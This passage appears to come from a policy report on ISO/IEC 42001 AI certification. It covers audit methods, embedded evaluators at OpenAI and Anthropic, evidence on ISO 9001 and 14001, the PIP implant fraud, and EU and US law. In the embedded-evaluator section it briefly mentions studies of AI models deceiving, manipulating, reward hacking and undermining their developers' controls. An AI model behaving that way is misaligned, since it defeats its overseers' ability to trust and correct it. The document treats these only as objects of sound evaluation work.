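Surve and colleagues keep the audit and try to get more out of it. Their method, CEDAR-42001, is for AI systems that control physical machines. It breaks clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions. An assessor records the evidence for each question, and fixed rules turn it into a finding, such as conformity or a major nonconformity. The method then adds four things to each finding:

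- the part of the system it concerns, such as sensing, decision-making or human supervision
- how mature the practice is
- how mature it should be, given the risk
- what the company should do next

The researchers wrote a set of records for Meridian, an invented company, and assessed them. Of the 159 answers, 143 conformed, or 90%. They then scored each conforming practice from 0 to 4 on monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system, and called an average of at least 2.5 "high assurance". Only 49 of the 143 practices reached it, or 34%. Other definitions of high assurance gave between 22% and 46%. The researchers invented the thresholds too, so the percentages are not evidence about real certified companies. They do illustrate how a practice can satisfy the standard with little evidence in the records that anyone monitors or improves it.

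The second example is a real incident from October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi stopped, then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. Surve and colleagues could answer only 51 of their questions from public sources, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. One concerned Cruise's disclosure of what had happened, and another concerned the decision to pull over. A normal audit would grade both as major. CEDAR-42001 assigns the disclosure to governance and the manoeuvre to the control software, so different people would have to fix them.

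The researchers applied the method in hindsight. They used the same accident reports to code the case and to interpret it, and accident reports focus on failures. They did not show that the method would have found the dangerous manoeuvre beforehand, and they have not tested whether two assessors would reach the same findings.

In CEDAR-42001, Surve and colleagues also accept that an ISO/IEC 42001 conformity assessment does not validate the safety or security of the system. Their method does not either, because the assessor still works from management records. A company can use the method to decide where engineers should test the control software, which is useful if the company then has them run those tests.

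### Evaluators inside the company

In late 2026, two leading developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what employees have. Under the terms in its update on independent evaluators, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

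OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

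Evaluators embedded at OpenAI will examine questions that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor need not. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. They will investigate whether training gives models an incentive to undermine their own alignment or the company's controls, and whether models do so during internal use. If all six worked full time, this one investigation would take roughly 500 person-days. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit of a 150-person client's whole management system takes 17.5 auditor days, though a company as large as OpenAI would need more.

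The work of Transluce, a research organisation, is closer to an ordinary audit because it starts from the client's own tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. They will assess how well those evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not have to judge the quality of a company's tests and can stop after confirming that the company defined them and followed them.

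Unlike a certifier, Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so readers should be able to learn what it could not access.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers, wants to make this kind of work more systematic. Its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), would give auditors deep and secure access to non-public information so they can verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. AVERI defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Readers could tell from the level how thorough an audit was, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has only one grade.

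But the embedded programmes lack much of what accredited certification already has. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, yet the company chose the assessors and negotiated the terms with them, and no accreditation body checks the assessors' work. Another developer could invite a weaker team on worse terms and give the arrangement the same name. Accreditation bodies already assess testing laboratories as well as certifiers, so they could in principle assess AI evaluators too. They would first need agreed methods to assess the evaluators against, and methods for testing an AI model for deception are much less settled than those for testing the strength of a steel beam.

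## Where the two sides part: does certification change conduct, and should law rely on it?

Both sides can accept that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines a company's management, not its models. A supporter would add that better management leads to better models, while a critic would say that companies only learn to improve their paperwork. ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, so most of the evidence on whether certification changes conduct comes from ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 14001 (environmental management).

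Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways a certification scheme can fail. The certificate may not match what the company does, or the company may meet every criterion but the criteria do not bring about the result the scheme's designers wanted. Stricter auditors can help with the first problem but not the second.

Companies choose whether to apply for certification, which makes it hard to tell whether a scheme works. If careful companies apply more often, certified companies will have better results even if certification changes nothing. If companies with poor records seek certificates to repair their reputations, certification can look less effective than it is.

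### Studies of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among those that survived, sales, jobs, payroll and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

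Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. For example, a company might adopt ISO 9001 because a large new customer demands a certificate, then grow because that customer places a big order. The findings are also a little discouraging for AI auditing because the gains were clearest in business results and small for injuries, the outcome closest to safety.

ISO 14001 is a better parallel because pollution, like a biased hiring model, mostly harms outsiders. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants regulated under clean-air rules. By December 2001, 151 of the plants had ISO 14001 certificates. The study measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as out of compliance. To deal with selection, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each plant was to seek a certificate,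 using its size, emissions, inspections, earlier compliance and other factors. They then corrected for that likelihood when estimating the effect of certification.

They concluded that certification cut the time a plant spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The raw gap was much smaller, about four days a year, with certified plants out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%. Even that gap is uncertain, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all plants, which cannot be right if the uncertified 96% averaged 12.5%.

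Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the statistical adjustments. Some adjustment is reasonable, because plants with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, and a simple comparison could make certification look less useful than it was. But the model assumes that a plant's past emissions affect its compliance only by changing its chance of joining. Potoski and Prakash report that their result does not depend on this assumption, but without it the correction relies on the assumed shape of the statistical model. Some plants may also have obtained their certificates partway through the two years, and the analysis would have counted these as certified too early.

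Later research has not settled the matter. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, screened 2,796 papers and kept 94. They found contradictory results and warned that the studies' similar methods tended to produce predictable and optimistic findings.

*Greener standards, cleaner production* (2025) lists 16 studies that measured environmental results rather than managers' opinions. Eight found an improvement and six found no significant difference. One found a reduction in one water pollutant but not another, and one found that certification reduced energy efficiency. The three largest studies had different results. According to the list, Potoski and Prakash found that certified plants reduced their toxic emissions more than uncertified ones. King and colleagues found no significant relationship between certification and toxic releases at 7,899 American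 plants, and Jeong and Lee found the decline in energy efficiency at 2,690 South Korean plants.

Counting results this way probably makes certification look a little worse than it should. Four of the six studies that found no difference only compared averages, in samples of 72 to 126 plants or companies, and could easily have missed a modest effect. However, one of the eight favourable studies had no uncertified plants for comparison.

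*Greener standards, cleaner production* also contains a new analysis of 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022, which allowed for each company's past performance. Companies with wider adoption of ISO 14001 used less energy per unit of output, emitted less greenhouse gas per unit of energy and used more renewable energy, but the carbon intensity of their non-renewable energy did not improve. Overall, the evidence suggests that environmental certification often helps somewhat, but not reliably enough for anyone to infer good performance from the certificate alone.

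### Certified companies that do not follow the standard

The results may be mixed partly because certified companies differ so much from one another. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified plants overall. Only the certified plants that had implemented ISO 14001 well did better than uncertified plants.

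The sample had only 72 plants, and selection is still a problem because a well-run plant may both follow the standard closely and pollute less for other reasons. But the result fits both sides' intuitions, since following the standard may well reduce pollution while outsiders can't tell from the certificate which plants follow it.

*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them, the sanctions they expected and their own capabilities. If employers bought our company's ranking model after seeing the certificate and never asked how the model was tested, the company would have less reason to take the tests seriously.

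Cihon and colleagues read the literature more favourably. They cite research linking ISO 14001 certificates to real environmental practices, and those practices to better performance. They also recommend that failing an assessment have serious consequences for the company, which fits the Chinese evidence. At present, a company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not have to tell its customers.

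### Direct evidence on ISO/IEC 42001

There is little direct evidence on ISO/IEC 42001. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) cites two empirical studies that report benefits after companies implemented it, one in logistics (Mazzinghy and colleagues) and one in clinical settings (Ranjbar and colleagues, 2024). The reported gains include resilience, reputation and customer trust, but a certificate could improve the last two without any change in a company's AI systems. The clinical study also came out within about a year of the standard's release, which left little time for lasting effects to appear.

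Research on AI accountability more generally has the same weakness. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of large language model applications and found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects, and that the field had no shared measures of accountability.

A randomised trial could give much better evidence of whether certification changes conduct. A government could offer to pay for certification at 200 small AI developers that wanted it, with half chosen at random to go first and the rest waiting two years. An outside team would test every developer's systems at the start and end of those two years, without knowing which group each developer was in. For hiring software, the team could measure the gap between the scores it gives to equally qualified men and women.

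If the gap narrowed more in the first group, certification would be the likely cause, because the order was random. If that group followed the standard closely but its models were no fairer, the standard's criteria would be at fault. If the companies obtained certificates without changing their practices, the audits would be at fault.

### The PIP breast implants

The hardest case for supporters of quality audits is a company that set out to deceive its auditor. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade gel. By the time French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received the company's implants.

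European law required PIP to use a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess products before they go on sale. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which examined the implants' design, assessed the company's quality system and carried out surveillance. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, but never inspected PIP's business records or the implants themselves. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland.

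Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspecting the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held (case C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But a notified body that had evidence of a possible problem with a device had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations.

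The court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but it left the conditions for suing them to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

The court was interpreting a directive from 1993, and the EU was already tightening its rules. The European Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013, and the Medical Device Regulation of April 2017 made them compulsory at least once every five years. During these audits, the notified body must test a sample of the devices or of the production process. For the highest-risk class, which includes breast implants, surveillance must also include tests of essential materials. Where appropriate, the notified body also checks that the quantities of materials match the number of finished devices,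 a check that PIP would have struggled to pass.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification resembles the old device rules more than the new ones, because routine audits are by appointment and nobody has to test the product. A dishonest developer could show auditors the test results for one version of a model and sell another. Auditors could make this harder by checking that the version in use is the one the developer tested, much as a device auditor compares silicone purchases with finished implants.

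The fraud shows that years of audits can miss a basic fact about a product when auditors rely on what the manufacturer chooses to show them, though a single case cannot establish how often quality audits fail.

### The certificate under the EU AI Act

The two sides also disagree about how much legal weight a certificate should carry. This is a separate question, because lawmakers could reward certification as an incentive even if its effects were modest. The EU AI Act gives no presumption of conformity to companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

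Under a presumption of conformity, authorities treat a provider as meeting the legal requirements a standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. Autischer and colleagues explain that only harmonised European standards have this legal effect, and only after their references appear in the EU's Official Journal. CEN's approval of ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 made it a European standard but did not give it this legal effect.

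Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. It must include written procedures for regulatory compliance, design, data management, and testing before, during and after development. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would already have much of this. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company write its own criteria for acceptable risk, while Article 17 ties the quality system to the Act's requirements.

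European standards bodies designed EN 18286 to support the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the AI Act. It follows AI systems through their life cycle and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 starts more from the organisation's own objectives. The draft of EN 18286 went out for public comment in October 2025. Publishing the final text does not by itself create a presumption of conformity, because the standard's reference must also be published in the Official Journal.

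Our company's ranking model would count as high-risk because employers use it in recruitment, but Article 43 would let the company assess itself under Annex VI. It would check its own quality system and technical documentation, then declare that the model conformed. Providers of biometric systems, including the emotion-recognition model that Autischer and colleagues rebuilt, can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must use a notified body under Annex VII.

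Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses both the quality system and the technical documentation for the particular AI system. It can examine training and test data and ask the provider to run further tests. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can also get access to the trained model when other reasonable ways of checking conformity have failed.

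| | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | AI Act, Annex VI | AI Act, Annex VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Certification body | The provider itself | Notified body |
| What the assessor examines | Management system | Quality system and technical documentation | Quality system and technical documentation |
| Outside testing of the AI system | Not required | None | Required if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory |
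| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Provider can declare conformity | Provider can declare conformity once certified |

Annex VII comes closer to what critics of ISO/IEC 42001 want, because an outside notified body can test the system and may run further tests during periodic audits. But Annex VII does not require regular unannounced audits, so the EU has not applied all the lessons of PIP.

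These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even after December 2027, our company will not need a notified body for its ranking model, so an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, despite its limits, could be the company's only outside audit.

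### Colorado's defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave ISO/IEC 42001 more weight. It required developers of high-risk AI systems, and companies that used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If the state's attorney general sued, a company could defend itself by proving that it had discovered and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with ISO/IEC 42001, with the AI risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, or with a comparable framework.

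Suppose an employer told our company that the ranking model was marking women down. If the company had encouraged such feedback and corrected the model, it could have used the defence, provided it followed the rest of the standard. It would not have needed a certificate, because the law referred to compliance, not certification. An accredited certificate would have been useful evidence of compliance, but the attorney general could have challenged it.

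The defence appears never to have taken effect. Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that does not include the general duty of care on which the defence depended.

Texas still has a looser version of the idea. A state law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify as such a framework, though the law does not name it.

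### Whether the law should give credit

The best argument for legal credit is that regulators cannot inspect every company. Potoski and Prakash note that, between 1996 and 1998, fewer than 1% of the 122,226 large regulated plants in the United States had inspections covering all three types of pollution. If certification makes companies find and correct some of their own violations, it can reduce violations at sites that inspectors do not reach.

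Legal credit for certification could also help companies justify the expense. Potoski and Prakash put the initial cost of ISO 14001 at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant, and argue that companies pay it largely for the reputation. A legal defence would give AI developers another reason to certify, especially small ones whose customers have never heard of ISO/IEC 42001.

But the same reward would attract companies that wanted only the defence. Clients already choose and pay their certifiers, and legal protection would make a lenient certifier more valuable to them. Our company also sets its own limit on the gap between men's and women's scores, so if conformity were a complete defence, the company would partly decide what discrimination the law allowed. Colorado reduced this problem by requiring companies to correct the violation as well.

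American environmental law provides weak evidence on legal credit. About 25 states protected companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations found in their own audits. Potoski and Prakash found no significant sign that these protections encouraged plants to join ISO 14001. Plants in states with audit protection spent about 6 percentage points more time out of compliance, after controlling for other factors, while plants in states with their own voluntary environmental management programmes spent about 6 points less.

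Potoski and Prakash caution that compliance records may have led to the state policies, rather than the reverse. They do not claim that ISO 14001 could replace mandatory rules, or that it would work if those rules were weaker. Plants inspected more often were more likely to join, so a law that rewarded certification by ending inspections might remove one reason companies take certification seriously. A smaller reward, such as a reduced fine for a company that finds and corrects its own violation, would be easier to defend on the present evidence.

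To learn whether a larger reward was justified, regulators could test AI systems from random samples of certified and uncertified companies. If the certified companies had far fewer violations, regulators could reasonably inspect them less often, whatever the reason for the difference. They would need to keep testing some certified companies at random, because a new legal reward would change which companies applied for certification. They could also compare auditors' findings before and after the reward took effect. If auditors reported fewer major nonconformities afterward but the random tests found as many violations as before, the auditors had probably become more lenient.
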